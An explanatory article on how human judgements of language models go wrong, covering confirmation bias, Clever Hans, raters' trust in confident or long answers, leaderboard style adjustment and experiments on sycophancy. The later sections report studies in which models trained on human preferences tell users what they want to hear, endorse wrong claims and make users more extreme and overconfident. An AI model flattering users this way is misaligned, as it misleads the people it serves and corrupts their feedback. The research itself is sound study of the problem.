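# Biases in human evaluation of language-model outputs and their effect on capability assessment

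## What does it mean for a judgement of a language model to be biased?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text, including answers, summaries and computer code. A model will attempt almost any task a person can describe, so nobody can list in advance everything it does well or badly, and people judge it by samples. Developers pay raters to choose the better of two answers, and use these choices to rank and train models. Professionals check a model's work before they rely on it. Many other people try a few questions of their own, or hear about a *success case*, a reported instance of a model doing something well, usually without mention of how many attempts were made.

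A judgement of a language model is biased when it errs consistently in one direction, either overrating or underrating the model. One person reads a fluent answer and credits the model with knowledge it lacks. Another saw a chatbot get long multiplication wrong in 2023 and still assumes that no model can calculate. Both will misjudge when to rely on a model, and the second may also fail to see what other people could do with it.

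### What people judge, and against what

A lawyer who asks a model to summarise a contract can judge the summary, predict how the model would handle other contracts or a tax question, and estimate how much time it saved her. She can easily confuse these judgements because they all come from the same experience. But a model that summarises one contract well may fail on the next, and even a model that is good at contracts may slow her down if she has to reread everything.

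Her verdict on the summary is an *output judgement*, which is any rating, preference or fact-check of one answer or a pair of answers. The natural standard for checking such a judgement is an answer known to be correct. *Automation bias*, for instance, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. An experimenter can detect it by planting wrong answers and counting how many the reader accepts.

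*Perceived capability* is what a person believes a model can do, including on tasks she has not seen it attempt. People infer how a model will do on new questions from the answers they have seen, and researchers call the rule for this inference a *human generalization function*. The rule can go wrong through *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard or similar for humans is also hard or similar for an AI system. Perceived capability should be compared with *measured capability*, which is how often the model succeeds on a defined set of tasks when the scoring does not depend on the judge's impression.

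Benefit is harder to measure, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model, and the lawyer sees only what happened, such as how long the job took. A researcher can estimate the difference by tossing a coin before each job to decide whether she may use the model, then comparing the average times. The researcher uses a coin because the lawyer, left to herself, would probably use the model on the jobs that suit it, and some of those would have been quick anyway.

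Many outputs, such as poems or career advice, have no known correct score. An experimenter can still detect bias in judgements of them by showing two groups the same text under different labels, for example "written by a person" and "written by AI". Because the text is identical, a consistent gap between the groups' average ratings must come from the label, although the gap alone does not show which group's ratings were more accurate.

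Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a review of the psychological research, stress that a bias is a systematic deviation and that occasional errors are not enough to establish one. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* illustrates the difference between bias and noise with a shooting range. If five shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye, their shared error is bias, whereas shots that scatter in every direction show noise.

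Averaging many judgements reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and 100 people independently guess the figure. If their guesses scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average will usually be within a point or two of the truth, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses (10/√100 = 1). If the guesses scatter around 75 instead, the average will be near 75, however many people guess.

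Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, also sets a standard for how far people should change their minds. In the 1960s psychologists showed people chips from one of two bags, one with 60% red and 40% blue chips, the other with the proportions reversed. If the bags start out equally likely and twelve draws, with each chip put back, give eight red and four blue, the odds on the mostly red bag are (0.6/0.4)⁴, about five to one, or a probability of about 84%. Hahn and Harris report that people in such experiments moved in the right direction but not far enough. Yet when they had to pay for each piece of evidence, they often bought too little before making up their minds, though in some studies they bought too much. The same user could therefore decide what a model is worth after three prompts and then be slow to revise that opinion over the next fifty.

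### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a survey of the research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term mainly for selectivity that people do not notice in themselves, so a barrister who deliberately argues one side of a case is not an example. Nickerson finds the bias even in people who have no stake in the answer.

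Judgements go wrong partly because people tend to consider only how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true, and forget to ask how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis only if the first probability is higher than the second. Nickerson expresses this as a likelihood ratio, p(D|H)/p(D|not H), where D is the observation and H the hypothesis. Suppose that a model solves a famous riddle. A model that reasons well would probably solve it, but so would a model whose training text merely contained the riddle many times. If the two probabilities are about equal, the ratio is about one, and the success is almost no evidence of reasoning.

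The classic experiment on how people look for evidence comes from Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by writing down other triples, with a reason for each. After every triple, he said whether it fitted. The students were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident, and they carried on if they were wrong. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

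A 19-year-old first-year student went about it like this:

| Triples she tried | Reply | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | All fit | Start with any number and add two each time (wrong) |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | Both fit | The middle number is the mean of the other two (wrong) |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | Both fit | The gap between neighbouring numbers is the same (wrong) |
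| 12 8 4 | Does not fit | Add the same number each time (wrong) |
| 1 4 9 | Fits | Any three numbers in order of magnitude (right) |

Her first nine triples were all evenly spaced. The eight that got a "yes" fit both her current guess and the true rule, so she couldn't use them to tell which was correct. Her second, third and fourth rules were nearly the same idea in different words. After 17 minutes, she tried 1 4 9, her first triple that wasn't evenly spaced, and the "yes" ruled out every guess that required even spacing.

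Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average before announcing, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. For every triple that agreed with the reasons they had written down, the six tried an average of 1.79 that clashed with them, compared with 0.24 among the rest. Six people is a small group, and Wason acknowledged that students used to number-series puzzles might have expected a single obvious answer. Being told they were wrong also helped a good deal. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten were right at the next attempt. A person who forms a wrong opinion of a language model from a few prompts may never get that correction.

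### When testing expected cases is sensible

Students given the 2-4-6 task tested a hypothesis only on cases where it predicted that the property they were looking for would occur. For many years psychologists took this as proof that people try to confirm their beliefs when they should be trying to refute them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called the students' approach a *positive test strategy* and argued that using it does not show a wish to be proved right. Whether the strategy can uncover a mistake depends on how the set of cases that the hypothesis picks out overlaps with the set that has the property.

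The guess "numbers increasing by two" can stand in several relations to the truth:

| True rule | How the sets lie | Can a triple that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a triple that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | The guess lies inside the true set | No, every such triple gets a "yes" | Yes: 2 4 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | The sets partly overlap | Yes: 1 3 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4 6 2 gets a "yes" |
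| Consecutive even numbers | The guess surrounds the true set | Yes: 1 3 5 gets a "no" | No, every such triple gets a "no" |

Wason built his puzzle to match the top row, the only one of the three arrangements where positive tests are useless. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which arrangement they face. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are usually the better choice if the property is fairly rare and the guess picks out about the right number of cases.

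Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a user's theory predicts 100 failures, of which 60 are real. If she tries a question on which she expects failure (a positive test), she has a 40% chance of seeing the model succeed and learning that her theory is wrong. If she tries one of the other 900, the chance of such a surprise is only 4.4%, because the model fails on just 40 of them. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to expose an error. In general, when a theory picks out as many cases as actually have the property, and those cases are a share *p* of the total, this ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which favours positive tests whenever *p* is below one half.

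If her theory instead covers only 60 questions, all of them real failures, then positive tests cannot reveal that the model also fails on other questions. The model fails 60 times out of 60, as she predicted, and each failure makes her more certain that she has found the whole problem. The 40 failures she missed are among the 940 questions that she had no reason to try. Designers of evaluations face the same problem with *unexpected failures*, which are failures of a kind that they did not think to test for.

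The advice to "look for disconfirming evidence" can therefore mean testing cases where one expects nothing to happen or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that these are often different cases. The right test also depends on which errors matter most. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should examine the applicants who look competent, even though this is a positive test.

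### ELIZA and Clever Hans

People have misjudged conversational programs for nearly as long as the programs have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program of the same name, which ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate". It found "you" and "me", dropped everything before "you", kept the words between the two and added a stock opening.

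ELIZA seemed to understand its users largely because it played a therapist. Weizenbaum observed that someone who tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his paper's remark that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces a more famous anecdote from his 1976 book, in which a secretary who had watched him write the program for months still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. That story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Weizenbaum also didn't report how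 many users were fooled, or for how long.

He also described the opposite error. Once someone explains how a program works, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and sees the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. That was a fair judgement of ELIZA, but as a general habit it is a downward bias, because an explanation doesn't change how often a program succeeds.

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans solved sums, read numerals and named dates by tapping his foot, and his answers were correct. His owner, von Osten, seems to have sincerely believed in him, and a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. The zoologist Schillings, who had been sceptical, became a believer after getting correct answers in the owner's absence.

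Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the tests that explained the horse's feat. Pfungst showed Hans numerals, sometimes so that nobody else present could see them. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When they repeated the problems knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

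The horse, Hans, was watching the questioner, who unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped at the jerk. Anyone who scored the taps made a sound output judgement, but the perceived capability was wrong because the questioner was doing the arithmetic. A language model cannot see a nod, but the wording of a question can reveal the answer the user hopes for. This matters because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

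Trials in von Osten's own courtyard produced evidence against his belief about his horse, Hans. In one series of 108 trials, Hans wore small blinders that he could sometimes see around. He was right in 82% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 24% of those in which he clearly could not. In another 39 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of them. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see. This raised Hans's score without a view of the questioner to about 53%, so he appeared not to need one.

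## Do raters mistake confident and polished answers for correct ones?

People who rate language models often have no easy way to check whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks a model about inheritance law can see at once whether the answer is clear and confident, but has to look up each claim to find out whether it is true. Experiments suggest that raters often judge an answer's correctness by how clear and confident it sounds.

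### Why readable text seems true

People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as having heard it before. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, apply this research to the rating of language models. They attribute the bias to the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of something affects people's judgement of its separate features. A rater who enjoys reading a summary may also rate it higher for accuracy, even if the form has a separate question about accuracy.

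Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used such impressionistic rating scales to judge the factual correctness and completeness of model answers. They recommend splitting an answer into single claims and checking each one. A rater who sees only "the usual dose is 50 milligrams" can't be reassured by polished writing around it.

Many evaluations ask for one overall score rather than a separate rating of accuracy, so the rater decides how much a false statement should count against a helpful tone or a neat layout. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how raters make this trade-off. They used 900 texts, some by people and the rest by four models of the time, written in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid online raters scored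 each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each text contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less. Ordinary raters also marked the errors, so these weights show only the penalty for false statements that a rater noticed.

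In the same experiment, the researchers tested for a halo effect by sometimes showing raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Seeing that an answer was irrelevant seems to have led raters to find other faults in it.

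### Confident answers and missed errors

To test the effect of confidence itself, Hosking and colleagues placed hidden instructions before the requests. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. A third asked for simple words suited to a child, and a fourth asked for an expert's technical language. The researchers collected 1,500 answers from five models, and separate groups of raters scored their quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive and complex they were. The assertiveness and complexity ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

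An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model really makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 answers themselves, to compare with the raters' marks:

| Instruction to the model | Raters found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
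| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common. By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the raters reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. Technical language had no comparable effect, since the raters' marks hardly changed between simple and complex answers.

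The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own figures also need some caution, because the researchers knew what they were testing and had only about 60 answers for each of the five conditions. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore seven or eight answers. The gap between raters and researchers is more reliable because it is large in almost every row.

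The raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little incentive to take their time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained raters with better incentives would do better.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores. The correlation was 0.68 (1 would be perfect), although this may partly be because good answers tend to sound assertive. The link also matters for training, because *reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to produce more of the answers people prefer. If people prefer confidence, the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate. The same process may also encourage sycophancy.

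Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with this method, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got equal quality scores. Command 52B, which Cohere had tuned on preference scores in a different way, sounded less assertive than models with equal scores. But the two models also differed in other ways, including their size and training data, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. A proper test would start from two copies of one model and train only one of them with this method.

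### Longer answers win more trust

Long answers usually contain more information than short ones, so preferring them may not be a mistake. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated length from correctness by giving the same answer with explanations of different lengths. Each of the 179 participants saw a model's answers to 40 general-knowledge or exam questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

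Participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

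A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it writes one, and users normally don't see them. In an earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, these internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities contained information about how doubtful an answer was that the explanations left out.

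Participants thought an answer was much less likely to be correct when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Their estimates were closer to the truth in cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. It is therefore sensible for readers to treat confident wording as a clue if the model sounds confident mainly when it is likely to be right. Otherwise, readers can gain more confidence than accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence became about 7 percentage points more accurate in their own answers, but 16 points more confident.

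Length also affects which of two answers raters prefer. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in ten Indian languages. When raters compared two answers to the same question, the longer one won slightly more often than chance. Its advantage grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then shrank, perhaps because the models wrote some of these languages badly and their longest answers turned into gibberish. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar pattern in English, where scores rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves.

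*PARIKSHA* did not deliberately vary the length of answers, so some of the longer ones may have deserved to win. But winning answers were not always accurate. When human checkers found made-up information in both answers, raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases, although they could have declared a tie.

### What a reader cannot see

Omissions are especially hard to notice when a text reads smoothly. Early translation programs often wrote awkward sentences, so readers knew to be careful, but language models translate fluently even when they drop part of the meaning.

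Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 English speakers to judge a system that supposedly translated English texts into Chinese and back. Participants saw each original together with the final English version and rated the translation against it from 1 to 7. The researchers had in fact prepared all the texts. The "readable" versions were ChatGPT paraphrases that prioritized ease of reading. For the "faithful" versions, a researcher edited these paraphrases to restore content that ChatGPT had simplified or left out.

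| Original | Version | Word overlap with the original | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Readable | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| Passages from Marcus Aurelius | Readable | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| Passages from Marcus Aurelius | Faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 |

Word overlap is the number of content words that the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the simple stories, participants preferred the faithful version, so raters do not always prefer the easier text. With the passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the faithful version had three times the word overlap of the other version, and participants rated the two almost identically.

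Mao and colleagues call this an *evaluability gap*, meaning that people had the evidence in front of them but their ratings did not reflect it. Participants may have missed the missing content, or they may have noticed it and thought that easier reading made up for it. A single overall rating cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study used only two texts of each kind, which also differed in genre and age. The researchers also collected ratings of the readable and faithful versions at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them. Real users of translation are often worse off than these participants because they can't read the original.

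### How leaderboards turn votes into scores

Public leaderboards rely on millions of quick judgements of this kind. On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. She votes for the one she prefers or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. According to Contrary Research, the site ignores votes cast after the names appear. Hiding the names keeps visitors' opinions of particular companies from affecting their votes, but it doesn't remove the effects of length or confident wording.

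The simplest ranking would list the share of votes each model wins, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look too strong. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, Arena at first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and then moved to the *Bradley-Terry model*. This statistical model gives each language model a strength, written β, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

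P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead then means odds of 10^(1/4), or about 1.78 to one, which is a 64% chance of winning a vote.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation then behind the site, posted a ranking that adjusted for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. They add a term to the formula for differences in style between the two answers. With length alone, it becomes:

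P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

The variable *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Lengths of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) give a *z* of only 0.02, whereas 40 and 20 give 0.33. The number γ measures how much length matters to voters, and the computer estimates it from the same votes as the strengths. This is possible because a model's answers vary in length, so the votes show whether it does better when it writes more than its opponent.

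Suppose that model A beats model B in 64% of their votes, which puts A 100 points ahead. A's answers are 600 tokens long and B's are 200, so *z* is 400/800, or 0.5. Suppose also that the votes on all the models give a γ of 0.8. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A's advantage in the votes, as the logarithm of the odds | ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575 |
| Part that the formula assigns to length | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
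| Part that remains as a difference in strength | 0.575 − 0.4 = 0.175 |
| A's adjusted lead in points | 0.175 × 400/ln 10 ≈ 30 |
| A's expected share of votes at equal length | about 54% |

A is still ahead, but it has lost 70 of its 100 points. Li and colleagues also adjusted for headings, bold text and lists, though length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick also dropped. Style mattered less in *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers chose between pieces of code and adjusting for length and response time hardly changed the broad ranking.

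### Is good style part of a good answer?

Style can be useful, so correcting for it may penalize better answers. Headings help readers find what they need, and an answer may be long because it is complete. In the worked example, the formula takes 70 points from A whether its extra 400 tokens are padding or detail that users wanted. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. For instance, when a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer may become both longer and better.

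Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied this question using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard that works much like Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When they also adjusted for length and vocabulary, the figure fell to 11%, because answers with more bold text tended to be longer. Their full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

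If style only misled voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to measured capability. The researchers compared the rankings with seven sets of benchmark results, which do not depend on users' votes. Adjusting for formatting made the agreement slightly worse on all seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark scores, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All of these changes could be due to chance, and each comparison covered between 10 and 38 models, so the results do not show that adjustment makes the ranking less accurate, but they do not support the idea that it makes the ranking more accurate either.

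A more believable ranking can't independently confirm that a style adjustment is correct because, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, its believability comes from what people already think of the models. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, switching on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, an order many people would find more believable. Choosing a correction because it produces the expected winner is a form of confirmation bias. This risk was present from the beginning, since Li and colleagues opened their account of style adjustment by asking why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested it should.

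A better test would show voters the same content and randomly vary whether it has bold text and headings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. They found that bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work, but those who continue a conversation may also be different users with different questions.

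### What leaderboards do in 2026

Arena has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026), and Compar:IA also adjusts for style by default. Zilinskas and colleagues would prefer leaderboards to publish the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting for style when ranking models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and Arena wanted to study how.

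The same kind of term can correct for other influences. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had unexpectedly offered users two answers instead of one. These users favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each. The correction for position is much easier to defend than the one for style, because an answer's position does not affect its quality. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for models that analyse data, also corrects for position and separately estimates how features of the models' reports relate to users' choices.

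Arena has also started to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, based on signals such as whether users download the resulting files or ask the model to try again. Users might still download a polished file full of mistakes, so these signals don't eliminate the problem entirely. Since October 2026, Arena has also scored agents partly on how often their computer commands fail. This is closer to a measure of capability, because describing a command confidently doesn't stop it from failing. However, another language model decides which failures count, and such judges have biases of their own.

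## Do people prefer answers that agree with them, and do models learn to supply them?

Someone who already thinks that rent control works may rate an answer in favour of it above an equally good answer against it. This confirmation bias also distorts their opinion of the model that wrote the answer. A leaderboard can adjust for an answer's length by counting words, but adjusting for agreement is harder because the leaderboard has no record of what each voter believes.

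The bias is hard to measure because users are often right. A model should agree with a user who thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia. Agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong, or if the user's claim needs a qualification that the model leaves out.

### Do existing votes favour agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in choices between pairs of answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had collected the choices from crowdworkers to train its models. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the chance by more than about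 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also chosen more often.

This analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement, and then score every answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). The grading model matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's data, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries:

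| Source of the choices | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

If agreement had no effect, the second and fourth columns would be about equal. They differ by 10.6 points for Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 for Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. Part of this gap comes from claims that deserved agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Arena's.

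When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid, the difference depended heavily on who was choosing. It was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, while the Community Alignment project may have encouraged people to think about values more explicitly. Arena voters also write their own requests, so the claim is often their own.

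Even people with no stake in a claim sometimes choose the answer that endorses it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to someone who held one of these misconceptions. One reply explained the mistake, and the other agreed as convincingly as possible. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold the belief and could not look anything up, so they probably erred because it is hard to tell a true argument from a persuasive one, rather than because of confirmation bias.

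### Experiments on agreement

Votes collected for other purposes cannot isolate the effect of agreement, because the answer that agrees more with the voter, on Arena for example, may also be better in other ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by choosing at random which people receive an answer that agrees with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Averaged across the models, 51% of the replies that took a clear position said the poster was not at fault.

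In their first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or shared the community's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
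|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| How right the participant was | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. The rise in quality ratings was modest compared with the change in how people saw their own behaviour, but a developer who measured only satisfaction would count the sycophantic model as an improvement.

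In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder, neither telling people that a reply came from an AI nor giving it a neutral, machine-like tone protected their judgement. PsyPost reports that participants often described the flattering models as fair and honest.

People also misjudge which chatbots are biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who stated their attitudes and how certain they were before being randomly assigned a type of chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain, yet participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

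The third of these experiments separated the effect of validating the user from the effect of presenting one-sided facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while the one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. A user who notices flattery and discounts it may therefore still be swayed by the selection of facts.

All these studies compared agreement with disagreement or criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also asked whether people want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already gives them. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. On neutral questions, all four were about equally accurate. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first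 version was still right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Another 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one. Perhaps people want only a certain amount of agreement, and ordinary chatbots already supply it. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user in 72% to 80% of cases on three tests where a neutral model would do so in about 50%.

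Tone may explain part of this result, because the instructions that reduced agreement could also have made the chatbot less warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone. Participants also didn't knowingly choose wrong answers, since the researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. In a companion study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. Another model judged the finished emails to be about equally good in every group.

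### How a leading question comes back as evidence

A user who suspects that remote work makes people lazy might ask, "Why does remote work reduce productivity?" The question assumes that it does, and the model's answer repeats the assumption and gives reasons for it. She takes this agreement both as evidence for her view and as a sign that the model is well informed, and her next question can then assume even more.

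In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) measured how far a prompt can steer a model's answer. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and gave each prompt to each of six models ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question. Half of them also told the model to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view. Each belief also appeared in reverse, so a model that ignored the stated beliefs would agree with them half the time.

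Stating a belief had little effect. Between 43% and 57% of answers matched it, depending on the topic, and the share was significantly above half for only four of the ten topics. Even that count may be too high, because the statistical test treats ten answers to the same prompt as independent. Asking for support or a challenge had a much larger effect, and 63% to 84% of answers went in the requested direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied least, at 59% across all topics, and Gemini 3 Pro most, at 84%.

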